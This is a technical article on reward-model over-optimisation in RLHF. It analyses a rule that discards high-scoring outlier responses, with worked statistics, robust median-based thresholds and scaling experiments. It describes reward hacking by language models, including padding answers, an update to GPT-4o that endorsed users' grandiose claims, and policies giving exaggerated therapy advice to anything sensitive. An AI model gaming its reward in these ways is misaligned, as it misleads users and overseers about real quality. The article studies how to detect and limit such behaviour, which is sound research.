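# Filtering high-reward outliers to limit reward model over-optimisation in RLHF

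## Reward models and over-optimisation in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and hard enough training against it produces responses that score well because of those mistakes. One proposed safeguard discards any response that scores unusually far above the average, on the view that such a score more often reflects reward-model error than outstanding quality.

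Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and began applying it to language models in 2019. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now often add training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, but they still use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as style and tone.

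### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a standard version of RLHF. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

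The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns these choices into scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, labellers should prefer each one half the time. They should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time if it leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 98% if it leads by four. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over all the pairs.

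That formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The offset can also vary by prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt, because both predict the same preferences. More data does not remove the offset, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned score converges to the real one only up to an additive constant. The error bound in that proof also grows as one response becomes nearly certain to win, so comparisons determine small gaps in quality more precisely than large ones.

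The zero point of a reward model's scores is a convention, and research groups choose it differently. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 on samples from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also set the starting model's average score to zero.

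No absolute score is therefore "too high". A score of 7 may be ordinary for one reward model and very unusual for another, and the same is true of two prompts under a single reward model. Any rule for discarding suspicious scores must define "high" relative to other scores, which is why the proposal counts standard deviations above a mean.

### What training does with a score

The language model under training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning; here it means a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for drift away from that copy:

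$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

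This objective has an exact solution, and it shows why a wrong score at the top matters so much:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The score sits in an exponent. If the reward model overrates a response by two points and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ideal policy produces that response $e^4$, or about 55, times more often relative to its rivals than it should. (A per-prompt offset $f(x)$ multiplies every response by the same factor and so cancels.)

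Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, since it would mean summing over every possible response. Reinforcement learning works towards it by sampling. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the response more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better it did than expected:

$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the average reward that the current policy earns on that prompt. A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to its size.

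Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $V$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, trains a critic alongside the policy to predict the remaining reward at each token. The critic is usually another language model of similar size. PPO also clips its updates, so that once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours, the gradient drops to zero. Clipping limits the size of each update but does not change the reward model's score.

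Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick, as in the formula that Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

One extreme score changes what the policy learns from every other response in the group. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The response that scored 3 contributes nothing to the update. If the top response had scored 4 instead, the mean would have been 2.5 and the response that scored 3 would have had a positive advantage of 0.45.

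Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and only the one with the highest score is kept. The policy's weights don't change, but the distribution of outputs still moves away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$. Fine-tuning the policy on the selected responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, makes this shift permanent. Selection depends only on rank, so a single overrated response among the $n$ can be selected over better ones.

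Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy straight on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. In place of a reward model's score it uses a quantity computed from the policy itself,

$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

and it minimises the Bradley-Terry loss with that stand-in, $-\log \sigma(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l))$. In the original outline people label the pairs. Developers who want more pairs than people can label can sample several responses, score them with a reward model, and take a high scorer as $y_w$ and a low scorer as $y_l$. Once the pair exists, the size of the gap between the scores plays no further part in this loss. A badly overrated response does its damage by getting into the preferred slot at all.

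### Proxy reward, true reward and exploited responses

All of these methods maximise the proxy reward, meaning the reward model's score. This only approximates the true reward, which is the actual response quality that people want. Over-optimisation occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while true reward stagnates or falls. It is difficult to measure because true reward cannot be observed directly. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and found that its score rose and then fell as they optimised against smaller models trained on its labels.

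Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter from the same textbook, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. With over-optimisation, the policy learns to earn higher scores from the reward model, even on new prompts, and the problem is the score itself. Lambert's examples include policies that repeat rare tokens which happen to raise the score, and an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that led the model to endorse users' grandiose claims about themselves.

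Padding is the best-documented case of reward-model exploitation. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One response gives the figure in a sentence. Another restates the question, gives the same figure, then adds a paragraph on why boiling points matter and a closing summary. If the reward model scores the second response higher, it is an exploited response, meaning that its high score comes from a reward-model error and not from its quality.

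The error plausibly originates in the comparisons used to train the reward model. *RRM* (2024) reports that in one set of reward-model training data, around 60% of the preferred responses were the longer ones. Some of that preference is surely deserved, since a longer answer can contain more information, but a reward model can learn to favour length itself. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. On WebGPT, a question-answering set, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where responses had little room to grow. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based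 only on length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model.

Padding of this kind need not produce outliers, because if training lengthens every response, the average score also rises and no single response scores far above it. Filtering extreme scores therefore helps much more when the reward model makes large errors on a few responses than when it makes small errors on all of them. Correcting the reward model is a more direct way to fix a broad bias. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, modelled the relation between length and score and corrected for it. When used for DPO and best-of-n, the corrected reward model produced less verbose responses and better results on a measure that adjusts for length.

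### Measuring helpfulness

A safeguard against over-optimisation is useful only if responses stay helpful, so helpfulness needs a testable definition. The InstructGPT team considered a model helpful if it followed instructions and inferred what the user meant when an instruction was unclear. Their main measure was which response labellers preferred. This measure is noisy, as labellers who had produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and they were judging prompts that other people had written.

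Because human judgements cost money, much research relies instead on a win rate from a language-model judge. In AlpacaEval, a common example, the model under test and a fixed baseline both answer 805 instructions. A judge model estimates the probability that each of the tested model's answers is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model that equals the baseline gets 50%. The 2024 version used GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge.

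Such judges also favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that changing only the baseline model's prompt, from asking for concise answers to asking for as much detail as possible, raised its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same two prompts.

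Correcting for response length can change whether training appears to have improved a model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO against a reward model. Its score on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which they ran without length control, rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On AlpacaEval, its average response grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole disagreement. Longer responses also don't always come with a lower win rate. The 8-billion-parameter version more than doubled its response length, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 50.2% to 53.5%. Responses lengthened in both runs even though both included a small KL penalty and passed the reward scores through a sigmoid, which shrinks the differences between high scores.

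Direct human comparison remains the check on these methods. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and records which they prefer. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. They call the Arena a silver standard because its visitors may judge surface features over accuracy. *ODIN* (2024) similarly argues that a well-formatted, verbose but less helpful response can fool human judges as well as reward models.

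## The removal rule and its settings

The removal rule discards a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ if

$$r(x,y) > \mu + k\sigma,$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of comparison scores, and $k$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. An equivalent form uses the z-score, $z = (r(x,y) - \mu)/\sigma$, which counts how many standard deviations a score lies above the mean. The rule discards any response with $z > k$. Adding a constant to every score leaves the z-scores unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model does no harm as long as all the comparison scores share it.

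In the simplest version, the comparison scores come from the other responses to the same prompt:

```
function filter(x, y[1..n], k):
    for each i: s[i] = reward_model(x, y[i])
    mu    = mean(s)
    sigma = standard_deviation(s)
    return every y[i] with s[i] <= mu + k * sigma
```

The next step, such as a training update, best-of-n selection or the construction of DPO pairs, uses the remaining responses. The formula does not specify which scores are used to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$, how large $k$ should be, or whether to remove responses with unusually low scores too.

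No published study appears to have proposed or tested exactly this rule for RLHF. The closest match is in *R1-Reward* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a reward model for images and text. Its algorithm drops samples whose advantage lies more than three standard deviations from the mean in either direction. It does this to stabilise training, not to detect exploited responses. In the paper's extreme example, the filter keeps every sample with a reward of 1 and drops only those with extreme negative advantages, which is the opposite of removing high-reward outliers.

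Other filters are less similar to the removal rule. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) ranks the responses to each prompt by reward. One version of the method trains only on the highest and lowest scorers, so it keeps the high-reward responses that the removal rule would discard. Outside language models, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a filter on agents in simulated environments that discarded any experience whose reward differed too much from a learned prediction. The agents failed to reach optimal performance because the filter also discarded legitimate and informative experience.

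### A worked example

Suppose eight responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.0. The mean is 1.625 and the sample standard deviation is 1.78. With $k=2$ the threshold is 5.18, so the rule removes the 6.0. With $k=3$ the threshold is 6.96, so the rule keeps the 6.0, even though it is 4.7 points above the next-highest score.

The filter keeps the top response, which scored 6.0, because that score is itself used to calculate the threshold. The other seven scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.22, so 6.0 is 23 of those standard deviations above their mean. Including it makes the standard deviation eight times larger. The filter would also keep a more extreme score. If the top response had scored 60, the threshold at $k=3$ would have been about 71.

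A very low score can also keep a very high one from being removed, because it raises the standard deviation. If the response that scored 0.7 had been gibberish and scored −4.0, the standard deviation would have been 2.68 and the threshold at $k=2$ would have been 6.39, so the rule would have kept the 6.0 at that setting as well.

### The largest possible z-score

These failures follow from a limit on how far any score can lie from the mean of its own group. Let $d$ be the distance of the top score above the mean of $n$ scores. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the other $n-1$ deviations must sum to $-d$. Their squares add up to the least when all of them are equal, in which case the total is $d^2/(n-1)$. The sample variance $s^2$ therefore satisfies

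$$(n-1)\,s^2 \;\ge\; d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1} = \frac{n\,d^2}{n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{d}{s} \;\le\; \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For eight scores the limit is 2.475 standard deviations, and the 6.0 in the example is already at 2.459. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), a guide for quality-control engineers, lists the limit as 2.85 for ten values and 3.02 for eleven. A three-deviation rule can therefore never remove a sample from a group of ten or fewer. For whole-number values of $k$, the rule needs at least $k^2+2$ scores, which is six for $k=2$, eleven for $k=3$ and eighteen for $k=4$.

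Common sample sizes fall below these minimums. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, gives 8 to 32 responses per prompt as a high count for GRPO and studies groups as small as two. For DPO, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, note that five samples per prompt are enough for significant gains. A per-prompt rule with $k=3$ would remove no responses in a GRPO run with groups of eight, and one with $k=2$ would remove none with five samples. The developer would see no error message in either case.

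Some software divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when it computes the variance, which raises the limit slightly to $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 2.646 for eight scores. At $k=2.5$, the 6.0 in the example survives if the divisor is $n-1$ but is removed if it is $n$. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, derive the same $\sqrt{n-1}$ limit for GRPO's advantages, which are z-scores within a group. As one reward grows without bound, its advantage approaches the limit and the differences between the other responses' advantages shrink toward zero, so the size of an advantage is a poor guide to how extreme the original score was.

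Larger samples raise the limit on a single outlier's z-score, but they don't help if exploitation is common. Cantelli's inequality implies that at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie $k$ or more standard deviations above its mean. That is 20% for $k=2$ and 10% for $k=3$. If a quarter of the responses in a batch share an exploit and receive the same inflated score, the filter removes none of them at $k=2$, however large the batch or the inflation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two outliers at 8.2 and 8.3, in which the outliers have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91.

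The rule can catch an exploit while it is rare but misses it once the policy has learned to use it. A developer who wants to use the rule against exploitation has to apply it from the start of training or compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from scores the exploit has not yet affected.

### A threshold based on the median

Statisticians usually deal with this problem by replacing the mean and standard deviation with quantities that a few extreme values cannot move. The median takes the place of the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median, takes the place of the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin define a modified z-score,

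$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(s_i - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}},$$

and suggest flagging values beyond 3.5. The constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normal.

In the eight-score example, the median is 1.05. The distances from it are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 4.95, and their median is 0.20. This gives the 6.0 a modified z-score of 16.7 and puts the removal threshold at a score of 2.09. The rule removes the 6.0 and keeps the 1.3, which has a modified z-score of 0.84. Replacing the 6.0 with 60, or the 0.7 with −4.0, does not change the threshold. The method tolerates outliers in almost half of the sample, and in the ten-number example it gives the two high values modified z-scores of about 26.

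Kim applied the same idea to GRPO, computing advantages from the median and MAD of each group. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model trained with two responses per prompt reached 78.9% with the usual mean and 83.5% with the median. The median version sampled a third response to obtain a unique median. With eight responses per prompt, the two versions scored 84.5% and 84.6%. These results support using robust statistics in small groups, but they do not test removal, because Kim kept the high-scoring responses and excluded only the median one, whose advantage was zero.

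If more than half of the scores are identical, the MAD is zero and a median-based threshold treats any score above the median as infinitely extreme. Median-based thresholds are also noisy in small samples. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations using normally distributed data without outliers, a cut-off of 3.41 gave a 10% false-alarm rate for samples of ten.

### Which scores supply the mean and deviation

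Taking the statistics from a single prompt means that responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, but the group is usually small. Its scores may also be nearly identical, so that a trivial difference produces a large z-score. If seven responses score 1.00 and the eighth scores 1.01, the eighth has a z-score of 2.47, and a rule with $k=2$ removes it even though it is only 0.01 higher. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a recommender system trained with GRPO. When the researchers divided by each group's own standard deviation, recommending an item that one of 40 people had named could earn the same advantage as recommending one that all 40 had named. They call this a worst case, not a typical outcome. Setting a minimum value for $\sigma$ prevents trivial differences from being inflated in this way.

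Pooling all the responses in a training batch gives a much larger sample, but it mixes prompts whose scores are not comparable. Each prompt's scores can carry an arbitrary offset, and prompts also differ in what a competent answer scores. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) notes that reward distributions vary substantially from prompt to prompt. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues that the standard for an acceptable answer varies too, since a precise factual question tolerates fewer flaws than a creative one.

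A batch might contain eight prompts with eight responses each. Seven of the prompts are hard, and their responses score around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The eighth is easy, and its responses score between 3.7 and 4.3. One response to a hard prompt exploits the reward model and scores 3.0, ten standard deviations above the average for the other hard-prompt responses. The pooled threshold at $k=2$ is about 3.5, so the rule removes all eight responses to the easy prompt and keeps the exploit. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn of the same mistake in factory data, where a daily sample may combine separate morning and afternoon samples.

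A compromise is to subtract each prompt's mean first and then compute one standard deviation from all the differences in the batch. If the eight-score group from the worked example shared a batch with seven ordinary groups, the score of 6.0 would lie about seven pooled deviations above its prompt's mean, and even $k=3$ would remove it. This method assumes that scores that reflect real quality are about equally spread on every prompt. If they aren't, the rule will remove too many responses to prompts where quality varies widely.

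Running values, which carry statistics over from earlier training steps, also enlarge the sample, but they have to keep up with the policy's rising scores. *DCPO* (2025) gives formulas for a cumulative mean that weights every past iteration equally. If the average score rises steadily from 0 to 4, this mean reaches only 2, and a threshold built on it will discard ordinary responses from the improved policy. An exponential moving average lags less because it gives recent steps more weight. *RLPR* (2025) uses one for a related filter that drops whole prompts whose rewards vary too little. The paper's reason for using a moving average is that the typical deviation shifts during training, so a fixed threshold would be too strict at some stages and too loose at others.

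The last option is to take $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the frozen reference policy. This policy has not been optimised against the reward model, so learned exploits do not inflate its statistics. The developer can also draw as many responses as the budget allows, and only has to do this once for each prompt. Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt from their starting models for this kind of estimate. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that already sets a threshold this way. Its transformation is centred on the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference policy's rewards, about one standard deviation above the mean, and flattens scores above that point without removing any responses.

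A frozen threshold can detect a change that affects every response, such as padding, which a threshold based on the current policy would miss, but it cannot distinguish padding from improvement. Once training has raised the average score by three reference deviations, a rule with $k=3$ discards about half of the policy's responses, whether or not the gain is real. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also compares responses with those of the starting model, but it uses their position in the reward model's internal representation rather than their score. Across 15 datasets and four language models, responses that exploited the reward model stood out clearly from the starting model's, while normal RLHF responses did not. This gives some support for using the reference policy as a baseline, but it is not evidence that the score alone would separate the two groups.

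### The size of k and the choice of sides

If honest scores followed a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, $k=1$ would remove 16% of them, $k=2$ would remove 2.3% and $k=3$ would remove 0.13%. Xiao and colleagues report that real scores are often skewed or clustered. An exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, so $k=2$ would remove 5% and $k=3$ would remove 1.8%, about 14 times the normal figure. The removed responses would include some of the best ones, which is the rule's main drawback.

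The right value also depends on the number of samples, because larger samples tend to have higher maximums. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that the largest of 40 normal values exceeds three deviations 5.3% of the time, and the largest of 100 does 12.6% of the time. Grubbs' test, a formal version of the removal rule, raises its cut-off with sample size. For eight scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags the top score at about 2.03 deviations, so it would flag the 6.0. According to NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, the test suits data that are roughly normal and contain a single outlier, and other tests work better when there may be several.

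Raising $k$ protects good responses but lets more exploited ones through. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate this with errors drawn from a distribution five times as wide as that of the good data. Only about 55% of the errors fall more than three of the good data's standard deviations from the mean, and half of those are below it. A one-sided rule with $k=3$ would therefore remove just over a quarter of the errors, even if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ were known exactly.

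One argument for removing only high outliers is that selection and training both favour high scores, so an overrated response can win best-of-n selection or become more likely, while an underrated one merely loses. Low scores also help teach the policy what to avoid. The main argument for a two-sided rule is stability, since an extreme value at either end can distort an update. Fu and colleagues tested a two-sided limit at one running standard deviation from the running mean, but they capped the scores instead of removing the responses.

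Iglewicz and Hoaglin would be uneasy with automatic removal on either side. They use z-scores and related measures to label values for inspection, and they recommend keeping an outlier in the analysis unless someone has established its cause. For RLHF, the practical equivalent is to log the responses that the rule removes and have people read a sample of them, which would show whether the threshold is removing responses that exploit the reward model or good ones.

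### Pass/fail rewards

The rule works only when scores vary in degree. If a program scores each answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a genuine pass and one obtained by reward hacking both score 1, so no threshold can separate them. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) handles this case by first keeping the responses with correct final answers, then using a separate detector to find the reward-hacked ones among them.

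If the rule is applied to pass/fail rewards, it removes passes when they are rare. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of rewards in a group of $G$ responses with $m$ passes as $\sqrt{m(G-m)}/G$, so each pass has a z-score of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$. In a group of eight, a lone pass has a z-score of 2.65, and a rule with $k=2$ discards it. Two passes have z-scores of 1.73, and both stay. The median-based version also discards a lone pass in eight, because the MAD is zero. Under both versions, the policy loses its only correct answer on the prompts that are hardest for it.

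## Scaling experiments on over-optimisation

The removal rule depends on a claim about individual responses, but the closest large body of evidence comes from experiments on whole policies, which track true reward as optimisation against a reward model continues. Gao and colleagues ran the first extensive experiments of this kind in 2022, and most later work uses their design.

### The gold-model design

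Gao and colleagues needed many measurements to fit a curve, and human labels were too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy by best-of-n or PPO and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

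This setup is simpler than real RLHF. The gold model's labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, whereas human labellers often disagree. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want, which is the main limitation given in the paper. Both kinds of reward model were built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that the comparison cannot reveal.

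### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from the reference policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave the reason for the square root in an Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For small changes, doubling the change in a policy quadruples its KL divergence but doubles the reward gained. Reward should therefore rise linearly with $d$ at first, and it roughly did in all of Anthropic's runs.

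The gold score follows that line only for a while. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit its path:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the average gold score relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient of the same name. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains turn into losses.

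Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, d^*.$$

With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, though best-of-16 gives a score of 0.99. At 60,000 samples the score falls only to 1.16, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion.

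With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gold score of 1.79. Because the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, small improvements in the reward model have a large effect. Cutting $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak score by a quarter. The curve is also flatter near its top than the best-of-n curve. Doubling the KL divergence from its value at the peak lowers the gold score by 8% under the reinforcement learning formula and by 17% under the best-of-n formula, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

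The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the formula still held. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near that point, and the researchers chose it over alternatives partly because it extrapolated better.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in line with $d$. A developer who has only proxy scores therefore can't use these laws to tell when the gold score has peaked. The removal rule also uses only proxy scores.

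### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and delayed their decline. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and in the reinforcement learning runs a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. They attribute the gap between $\alpha$ and the proxy's own slope to ordinary noise in the scores.

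More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher score.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The team tested only these two sizes.

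In these runs, the KL penalty, the standard defence against over-optimisation, let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on gold score was similar to that of stopping training early. According to the paper, this result may be sensitive to training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score in the end.

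### Splitting human preference data

Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect with reward models trained on human choices. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and used the second to check the scores, as a test set would. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second did.

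Across reward models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the gap opened at high scores, and larger models were less prone to it. When the team trained a small policy against an equally small reward model, the policy eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

This method probably understates the problem. Both reward models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so if the crowdworkers favoured padding in both halves of the data, both models will overrate it and no gap will appear between their scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures make the experiment inconclusive. They also asked crowdworkers to compare policies from different points in training. The policies improved considerably, but the human ratings did not match the reward model's predictions.

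Over-optimisation led some earlier policies to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores lay in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. Crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two responses when producing the harmlessness data, so the reward model was trained on few examples of good answers to sensitive requests.

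Bai and colleagues blamed a lack of training data at high scores and proposed collecting more. They had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policy, retrained the reward model with these comparisons included, and trained a new policy. The removal rule would discard some of the responses that this approach sends to crowdworkers.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that $k$ rounds of retraining, each covering a distance $d/k$, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ if the constants stay fixed. In the example above, four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to about 4.3, which seems too optimistic. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a later simulation with a gold model, found that over-optimisation diminished with each round, but improvements began to level off after three.

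### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of preference pairs. They tried seven regularisation strengths for each method, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

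Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak regularisation, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but can't determine its exact form.

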